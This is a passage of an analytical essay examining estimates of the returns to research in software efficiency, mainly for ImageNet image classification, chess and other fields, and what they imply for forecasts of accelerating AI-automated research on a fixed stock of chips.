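To measure research input, Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, to count the people who had written papers on both computer vision and deep learning, counting each person once. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the number of authors gave them r = 1.45 with the nine-month doubling time. This implies that the number of authors grew at a rate of 0.92 / 1.45 = 0.64 a year, doubling every 13 months. Between 2012 and 2022 it would have doubled 9.2 times, a nearly 600-fold increase,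 while efficiency doubled 13.3 times.

The next table divides other measurements of ImageNet progress by the same growth in authors.

| Measurement | Doubling time | g_A per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Erdil and Besiroglu | 9 months | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| Training, fast end of their interval | 3.55 months | 2.34 | 3.7 |
| Training, slow end of their interval | 25.4 months | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Training, Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 0.52 | 0.8 |
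| Inference at AlexNet's accuracy, Hernandez and Brown | 15 months | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Inference at ResNet-50's accuracy, Hernandez and Brown | 13 months | 0.64 | 1.0 |

The number of authors doubled every 13 months, so r is above 1 only if efficiency doubled faster than that. Efficiency doubling times of 9 and 16 months are statistically compatible estimates of the same rate of progress, but the first puts r above 1 and the second below. The inference rows are closest to what the threshold for r requires because they measure the compute needed to run a trained network. They put r at about 1 or slightly below.

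The rows from Hernandez and Brown are approximate, because their measurements end in 2017 or 2019 while the growth rate for authors is an average up to 2022. The number of authors probably grew faster in the early years, when the field was small. Using the growth rate for those years alone would lower r further.

Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated returns to research by dividing growth rates, as Erdil and colleagues note. It found that the cost of computing power had historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for GPUs between 2006 and 2022. Forethought cites these results but cautions that they may be somewhat too high.

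Dividing the two growth rates can give a badly wrong r when growth isn't steady. If the number of researchers in a field never changes, they still make improvements every year, although at a slowing pace. Efficiency grows while research input doesn't, so the division gives an infinite r, even if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Slow growth in research input causes a milder form of the same error.

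### The published estimate of 1.4

Erdil and colleagues therefore prefer Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values (the prior) and uses the data to narrow it. They added random fluctuations to the Jones law, so efficiency need not follow it exactly. They chose priors for β and λ with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7. Together, these priors give r a very wide 90% interval, from 0.03 to 37.5.

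For vision, they updated this prior on one observation, the total rise in efficiency from 2012 to 2022 implied by the nine-month doubling time, combined with the number of authors over the same years. The resulting median for r is 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. The 25th percentile is 1.2, so the calculation gives r a more than 75% probability of being above 1.

The median is almost identical to the 1.45 from simple division, but it doesn't independently confirm that figure. Erdil and colleagues also had to set a typical speed for early progress in the prior, and they chose one that made steady growth in both efficiency and research input the usual outcome. In steady growth, r equals the ratio of the growth rates, so the prior pulled the Bayesian estimate toward that ratio. They acknowledge that this choice strongly affects the results.

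The interval from 0.8 to 2.4 is also too narrow to reflect all the uncertainty, because the calculation takes the nine-month doubling time as given. Under simple division, uncertainty in the doubling time alone gives a range for r of 0.5 to 3.7.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) repeated the analysis for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They counted papers instead of authors, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. Their central estimate for vision is again above 1, as are those for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, with language models the highest. But the uncertainty is large enough that they regard the results as lying on both sides of 1.

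For language models they also tried the resources of a single company, OpenAI, as the research input. They estimate that its spending on compute grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while efficiency grew by 1.1. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, this gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

So the language model estimate drops from well above the threshold to just below it when the input is one company's resources instead of published papers.

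The efficiency figure matters just as much. Earlier estimates of r for language models assumed that efficiency rises threefold a year, while Epoch AI's essay on software progress estimates tenfold. With the same research input, this change would roughly double r, because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain and ln 10 / ln 3 is about 2.1. The essay expects a larger, several-fold increase.

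### What one data point can identify

The Jones law has three unknown constants, θ, β and λ. Each consecutive pair of efficiency measurements, together with the research input between them, provides one equation, so finding all three constants takes at least four measurements, and more if progress is noisy. The vision data provide only one equation because they contain only a starting point and an end point.

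One equation can still constrain r, because in steady growth r depends only on the two growth rates. It constrains β and λ individually much less. For vision, the 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 4.1 for β and from 0.3 to 6.0 for λ. Each interval spans a factor of about 20, compared with a factor of three for r.

This matters for forecasts because r determines whether progress accelerates, while λ also affects how quickly it does so. If AI systems do all the research on fixed chips, the Jones law implies that each doubling of efficiency takes

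2^(β − λ)

times as long as the last. With r = 1.4 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before. With the same r, that becomes 91% if λ is 0.5 and 67% if λ is 2. If the first doubling took a month, the model would reach infinite efficiency after about 11 months with the lowest of these values of λ and after about three months with the highest. The vision data cannot distinguish between them. The median estimate of λ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider an exponent above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the estimate of r is sound even if its two components are not.

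A single observation also can't test the law itself, because the constants can be chosen to fit any rise in efficiency. This is true even with λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect.

Even many observations may not be enough to estimate returns to research reliably if efficiency and research input rise together. Erdil and colleagues show this with data that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assembled on American productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that, for estimating β and λ separately, the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25, close to Bloom's 0.32, but only by assuming that research has some effect. The data alone could not rule out that it has none (p = 0.13).

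### Chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. SAT solvers search for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. For chess, the researchers measured research input by the number of tests that the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, run on proposed changes. For the other fields, they used the number of authors. The growth rates in the table are implied by the published ratios.

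| Field | Efficiency doubling time | Growth of input per year | Ratio of growth rates | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solving | 2 years | 0.08 | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Chess | 15 months | 0.23 | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |

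The intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI says that none of these results differs significantly from 1, but the whole interval for SAT solving lies above 1.

SAT solving's efficiency improved much more slowly than that of image classifiers, but it has the highest r because the number of authors in the field grew by only about 8% a year. Its doubling time is also uncertain, because Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining Moore's law with one study's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The reinforcement learning figure instead measures how much practice a program needs to reach a given score in a game.

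Chess has far better data than the other fields. Stockfish's developers measure its playing strength after updates, which gave Erdil and colleagues 255 data points since 2013, along with daily counts of tests. They converted strength into efficiency by treating about 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of computation. They could estimate β (0.48) and λ (0.39) separately, with fairly small errors, because they had so many observations and because tests and efficiency rose less closely together than the American series did.

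Erdil and colleagues could also check whether research input matters. A model in which tests affect progress fits the chess data significantly better than one in which they don't (p = 0.004). It was also slightly better at predicting the last fifth of the data after they had fitted it to the rest. No such check is possible for vision. For these reasons, Epoch AI trusts the chess estimate most, and regards it as weak evidence against a foom. The estimate is only about 1.2 standard errors below 1, so the true value could easily be 1 or higher.

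Dividing the growth rates can also be misleading. For chess, it gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, because it treats all of the improvement as a result of increased testing. Tests grew by only 0.23 a year, and much of the improvement would have happened even if their number had stayed constant. The error is probably smaller for vision, where the number of authors grew nearly three times as fast as chess tests did, but we can't tell how much smaller from one data point.

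The chess estimate also has weaknesses. The developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make testing appear to have more effect than it does. The fixed conversion from rating points to computation is doubtful too, since the benchmarks reported in reply to Christiano suggest that doubling computation adds fewer points the more computation an engine already has. If the same holds for today's stronger engines, their recent gains are equivalent to more computation than the fixed conversion implies, and r is probably higher than 0.83.

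### From the vision estimate to a forecast

Forethought uses the same results but gives priority to the field that most resembles modern AI, whereas Epoch AI gives priority to the one with the best data. Forethought lists the vision estimate first among its reasons for thinking that r is currently above 1, and expects the results for chess, reinforcement learning, SAT solving and linear programming to be less relevant to the most advanced AI. This matters because the chess estimate is below 1 and the vision estimate is above 1.

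Forethought also estimates r for algorithms in general. Median efficiency on large problems improved by 28% a year across many families of algorithms, while programming employment and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Forethought has little confidence in this figure because programmers and graduates are a crude measure of research on algorithms.

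It then adjusts its estimate in three steps:

1. Better training algorithms combine with other improvements, such as running a trained model faster or giving it better tools. Including these might raise r by up to a factor of two.
2. Efficiency measurements miss much of the value of entirely new capabilities, which might double r again. Forethought's best guess at this point is between 1 and 4.
3. Past progress took place while researchers had more and more computing power for experiments. With the amount of hardware fixed, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

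The two upward adjustments could together quadruple r, and the downward one halves it. Using a doubling time of 16 months instead of nine would reduce the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 0.8, a smaller change than the combined upward adjustments. Forethought's final range therefore depends more on its judgments about capabilities and hardware than on the ImageNet measurement it starts from.

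## How far the returns estimate can be trusted

Erdil and colleagues estimate that r for computer vision is 1.4. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, and a 29% reduction would bring the estimate down to that level. Several objections would lower the estimate by at least that much, and a few would raise it.

### The efficiency rate

If the growth in authors stays fixed, r is inversely proportional to the efficiency doubling time t, in months:

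r ≈ 1.4 × 9 / t

A doubling time of 12 months, halfway between Erdil and Besiroglu's nine and Hernandez and Brown's 16 on a logarithmic scale, gives 1.05.

We can roughly add the uncertainty in the doubling time to the published range for r, 0.8 to 2.4, by treating both errors as log-normal and independent. The 5th to 95th percentile range then widens to 0.5–3.8, and the probability that r is above 1 falls from about 84% to 71%. This calculation still centers on a doubling time of nine months, so it gives no weight to Hernandez and Brown's slower rate. Hernandez and Brown thought their method understated progress, which could justify keeping the higher estimate.

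### Compute as a research input

The estimate of 1.4 counts only people, but researchers also need computation for their experiments. If AI systems took over research on a fixed stock of chips, the supply of labor would grow while the supply of computation for experiments would not. Suppose that research input I combines the two like this:

I = L^(1−ε) × K^ε

L is labor, K is compute for experiments, and ε is the compute elasticity, the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1%. If K is fixed and L grows in proportion to efficiency A, research input grows only as A^(1−ε). In the Jones law, progress then speeds up only if λ(1 − ε) is larger than β, so the number to compare with 1 is

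(1 − ε) × r

The best evidence on ε for vision comes from Besiroglu and colleagues, who collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 and used 136 of them in their regressions, 96 for image classification and 40 for object detection. They measured each model's improvement, on the log-odds scale, over the baselines researchers were using at the time. They related this gain to the model's compute and its authors' "human capital". To measure human capital, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications to reduce the authors' track records to one number that predicts a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference.

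In image classification, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute was 0.11 to 0.14, so doubling compute was associated with 8–10% faster progress. The elasticity for human capital was 0.25 to 0.35, so doubling it was associated with 19–27% faster progress. Compute accounted for 29–31% of the combined effect, compared with 41–44% in object detection. If compute's share is 30%, r falls from 1.4 to 0.98, almost exactly the threshold.

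Ho and Whitfill use a larger share, two-thirds, which reduces 1.4 to about 0.5. They start from the economic argument that competing companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, and guess that compute makes up 59–75% of research spending at AI companies. The table applies both shares to different efficiency doubling times by simple scaling, with everything else in the estimate unchanged.

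| Efficiency doubling time | r, no compute adjustment | r, compute share 30% | r, compute share two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 16 months | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 25 months | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With a two-thirds share, r stays above 1 only at the fast end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

The adjustment may be too small, because it assumes that the number of authors grew as fast as total research input. Compute probably grew faster. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used for milestone deep learning models doubled about every six months, while the number of vision authors doubled every 13 months. If compute for vision experiments also doubled every six months and had a 30% share of research input, total research input grew by 0.86 a year instead of 0.64. That lowers r to about 1.0 before the adjustment for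 fixed chips and 0.7 after it.

The 30% share is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues got similar shares when they grouped the models into periods of 6, 12 or 18 months, and leaving out a few models at random rarely changed the estimates much. But they measured gains in performance, not efficiency, and a larger training run can raise accuracy without any new idea. They also counted only the compute used for published models, leaving out failed experiments and earlier searches. They acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit. If a team with twice the score contributes four times as much to a project, the elasticity for human capital halves, compute's share rises to about 45%, and the adjusted r falls to 0.8.

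The same adjustment can turn a forecast of accelerating progress into one of slowing progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. For simplicity, the calculation ignores limits on compute and data. If we multiply λ by 0.7, for a compute share of 30%, each doubling takes about 2% longer than the last. If we multiply it by a third, each takes 46% longer.

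### Cheaper and smaller experiments

One reply, from Forethought, is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. Forethought points out that algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

Chan and colleagues answer that this doesn't help by itself if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Suppose a lab can learn what works only from experiments a tenth the size of its largest run, and has chips for ten of them. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the lab can repeat its old experiments with half the computation. But its largest run also becomes twice as effective, so its experiments have to become twice as effective too. Each new experiment then takes as many operations as an old one did, and the lab can still run only ten.

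The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and better methods may exist, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales.

In image classification, small-scale experiments only sometimes show what will work at larger scale. NASNet's building block was found using small images and later set an ImageNet record, but the Vision Transformer's advantage appeared only when it was trained on a very large dataset.

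The adjustment also assumes that labor can partly replace compute. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, 1 in the formula above, and higher if replacement is easier. Besiroglu and colleagues found values close to 1 for vision. Estimates for AI companies vary much more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites two by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who got 2.58 when they counted all research compute and about zero when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

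If 2.58 is right, a large increase in AI researchers could make up for the missing compute, and the correction to r would be smaller than the table suggests. If the value is zero, progress with fixed compute can't keep accelerating, whatever r is. Even the value near 1 for vision comes from a period when people and compute grew together, so it's weak evidence about what would happen if labor grew a thousandfold and compute stayed the same.

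### Progress made while compute was growing

Growth in compute could also have inflated the measured efficiency gains. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r come from years when training runs grew rapidly. Some improvements, such as the Transformer, help much more in large runs. If growing runs made new methods more valuable, part of the measured software progress came from compute, and r would be lower with a fixed or slowly growing stock of chips.

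Chan and colleagues define r as the effect of more research labor while compute stays roughly constant, but the estimates they use come from a period when compute didn't stay roughly constant. They acknowledge that this biases r upward but don't estimate by how much.

Forethought's calculation for language models gives a possible size for the bias. In that calculation, progress slows from a doubling every 7 months to one every 13. If progress in vision slowed by the same proportion, r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.75. However, the evidence that gains depend on scale is weaker for ImageNet than for language models.

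*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a simple formula to show what the problem would look like in its most extreme form:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability can't rise above T² without more chips, however much research AI systems do.

One reply, from the same paper, is that researchers may have found methods that favor large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of compute, and when compute is scarce they can't test methods meant for much larger runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, research might turn toward making better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Past data would then understate what is possible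 with a fixed number of chips. This is plausible, but it means past estimates of r describe a different kind of research from the kind a forecast needs to cover.

### Ideas from other fields and miscounted researchers

Counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning leaves out much of the work behind image classification. The Vision Transformer uses an architecture first developed for text, and people who worked on optimizers or software libraries may never have written a vision paper. The count also includes many people who never tried to make image classifiers more efficient, such as those who applied existing networks to medical scans.

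Wrongly leaving out or including some people doesn't affect r if their number grew as fast as the rest, because r depends only on growth rates. Chan and colleagues make this point about the boundaries of any field, and conclude that the error could be in either direction. The estimate of r would fall to 1 only if the true research input had doubled about every 9 months instead of every 13.

Some invented numbers show how much plausible errors could matter:

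| Invented case | Growth of true input per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| The author count is right | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Half of the input came from other fields, where it grew by 0.4 a year | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| The share of authors working on efficiency fell from 20% to 5% in ten years | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| The share of authors working on efficiency rose from 5% to 20% in ten years | 0.78 | 1.15 |

The third case seems more likely than the fourth, because as classifiers became useful, more people could publish papers that applied them without improving them. Researchers who joined later may also have contributed less on average than the first few hundred. Either would mean that useful effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, so r would be higher than 1.4.

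But some of the growth in authors came from vision researchers who switched to deep learning after AlexNet. They count as new effort if the question is how fast neural networks improved, but not if it is how fast image classification improved by any method. Leaving them out would also raise r.

Changing what we count within the same field makes less difference. Ho and Whitfill's count of papers gave a central estimate of 1.26 for vision, with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Counting papers doesn't test the effect of where we draw the field's boundaries, because a list of vision papers leaves out the same outside work as a list of vision authors.

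Ho and Whitfill also think the true returns for language models may be higher than the estimates based on a single company's staff and compute. Companies draw on academic research, and academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' own. A counterargument is that outside ideas may be less useful because they often don't work at the scale of the largest models.

Errors in counting researchers are therefore the main reason to think r could be higher than 1.4. They could offset a 30% compute share, but probably not a two-thirds share, because offsetting that would require the true input to have grown by less than 0.3 a year.

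### Training efficiency and running efficiency

The nine-month doubling time is for the efficiency of training a classifier, while the threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI systems. Chan and colleagues explain that training efficiency can be used in its place only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gains in capability that more efficient training allows. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

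Forethought avoids the problem by treating the two rates as equal. For language models, it estimates a doubling time of about 8 months for training and about 4 months for running costs. It considers 8 months too slow because that figure leaves out improvements made after the main training stage, and 4 months too fast because that figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. It therefore uses 6 months for both.

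Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train and to run image classifiers fell at similar rates, so substituting one rate for the other hardly changes r. The substitution is a bigger problem when a vision estimate is applied to other AI systems, where the two rates may differ.

Tadepalli goes furthest in replacing the measure. The main input is the fall in the price of running language models that reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Efficiency measured this way grows 3.2-fold a year, or 1.17 in continuous terms. Because that figure comes from few models over a short period, Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency, one of which is Erdil and Besiroglu's for ImageNet. The average is 0.92 a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86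 a year, so

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The growth rate for ImageNet alone happens to be 0.92 too, so the difference between 1.07 and the 1.45 that Erdil and colleagues got by dividing growth rates comes entirely from the research input. Company staff grew faster than the number of vision authors. Using only the estimate of running efficiency would give 1.36, and using only the lowest of the four estimates, which leaves out every gain that depends on scale, would give 0.1. Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress on fixed chips would keep accelerating, more than learning all the other inputs together would.

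### More copies or better researchers

In Tadepalli's model, an r above 1 isn't enough for progress to keep accelerating. In the standard model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. More efficient AI systems produce more work on the tasks they can already do, and more capable ones take over new tasks. For progress to keep accelerating, both efficiency and capability must improve fast enough, because the slower one eventually limits progress. In simulations that vary all the inputs over their plausible ranges, efficiency improves fast enough in 56% of cases, capability in 85%, and both in 49%.

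The model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including it would raise the growth of research input to about 1.15 a year and lower r to 0.8, before any adjustment for fixed chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also treats r as only part of the condition for accelerating progress. It estimates r, the returns to research, at about 1 for language models, since efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year. It then multiplies r by the effect of efficiency on capability and the effect of capability on research. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index, so progress on fixed chips would accelerate if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

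As a rough check, the authors use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI while Anthropic's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and the authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Using the vision estimate of 1.4 for the returns to research would lower the threshold from 15% to 11%, still above 9%, and using 0.8 would raise it to 19%. So even if the vision estimate were right, it would not show that progress had already become self-sustaining. But the authors expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve.

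Direct measurements also suggest that adding AI labor may not have the same effect as adding human labor. The same paper reports an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The experiment covered one task and one generation of agents, but it's a reason not to assume that r for human authors also applies to copies of an AI system.

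The estimate of r could also be too low for modern AI systems. Chan and colleagues point out that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, counting copies understates how much a more capable AI system adds to research. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training stage, such as better use of tools. Both factors would raise r, but data on image classifiers can't show by how much.

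### Whether r stayed the same

The estimate of 1.4 is a single average for 2012 to 2022. If the number of authors grew steadily, r could have stayed constant or fallen from 2.0 to 0.8 and the average would be the same. In the second case, the efficiency doubling time would have lengthened from about 6.5 months to 16 months, and r would have been below 1 by the end.

Hernandez and Brown's efficiency records allow a rough check of the returns estimate. The table divides the records into three periods of similar length and assumes that the number of authors grew by 0.64 a year in each.

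| Period | Rise in efficiency | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 to September 2014 | 4.3-fold | 13 months | 1.0 |
| September 2014 to April 2017 | 2.6-fold | 23 months | 0.6 |
| April 2017 to May 2019 | 4-fold | 13 months | 1.0 |

There is no clear decline in r across the three periods, but each period's estimate depends on one or two record-setting networks, so a decline is still possible. If the number of authors grew faster in the early years, as seems likely, r was lower in the first period and higher in the last than the table shows.

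Starting at AlexNet may also bias the estimate. AlexNet opened up a new approach, and researchers may have found the easiest improvements soon afterward, so an average that starts there could be too high for a mature field. In the efficiency records, however, efficiency rose no faster in the first period than in the last. Starting with AlexNet also leaves out AlexNet's own large gain, which would make the average too low. And a productive period attracts researchers, so research input grows faster too, which partly offsets the effect on r. Testing for this bias would require comparable data from before 2012 or from fields that didn't have such a breakthrough.

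A forecast also has to allow for r falling as software approaches its limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this by lowering r by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at the limit. Forethought guesses that the limit lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI systems able to do all AI research. If r started at 1.4, it would fall below 1 after two-sevenths of that distance on a logarithmic scale, which is an efficiency gain of between about 50-fold and 37,000-fold. Forethought's starting value is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for limited compute and for AI systems becoming smarter.

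Automated research would also lie far outside the range of the vision data. The number of vision authors grew by about 90% a year, compared with the few percent a year typical of the economies for which Jones devised the equation. Forethought imagines a sudden 900-fold increase in research labor, with 30 AI systems replacing each researcher and each thinking 30 times as fast. With the median λ of 1.4 for vision, the Jones law implies that progress would immediately become about 14,000 times faster, or about 24 times faster with a two-thirds compute share. Forethought expects a speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, based partly on surveys of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues note that the usual equations fail for very large amounts of labor, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.
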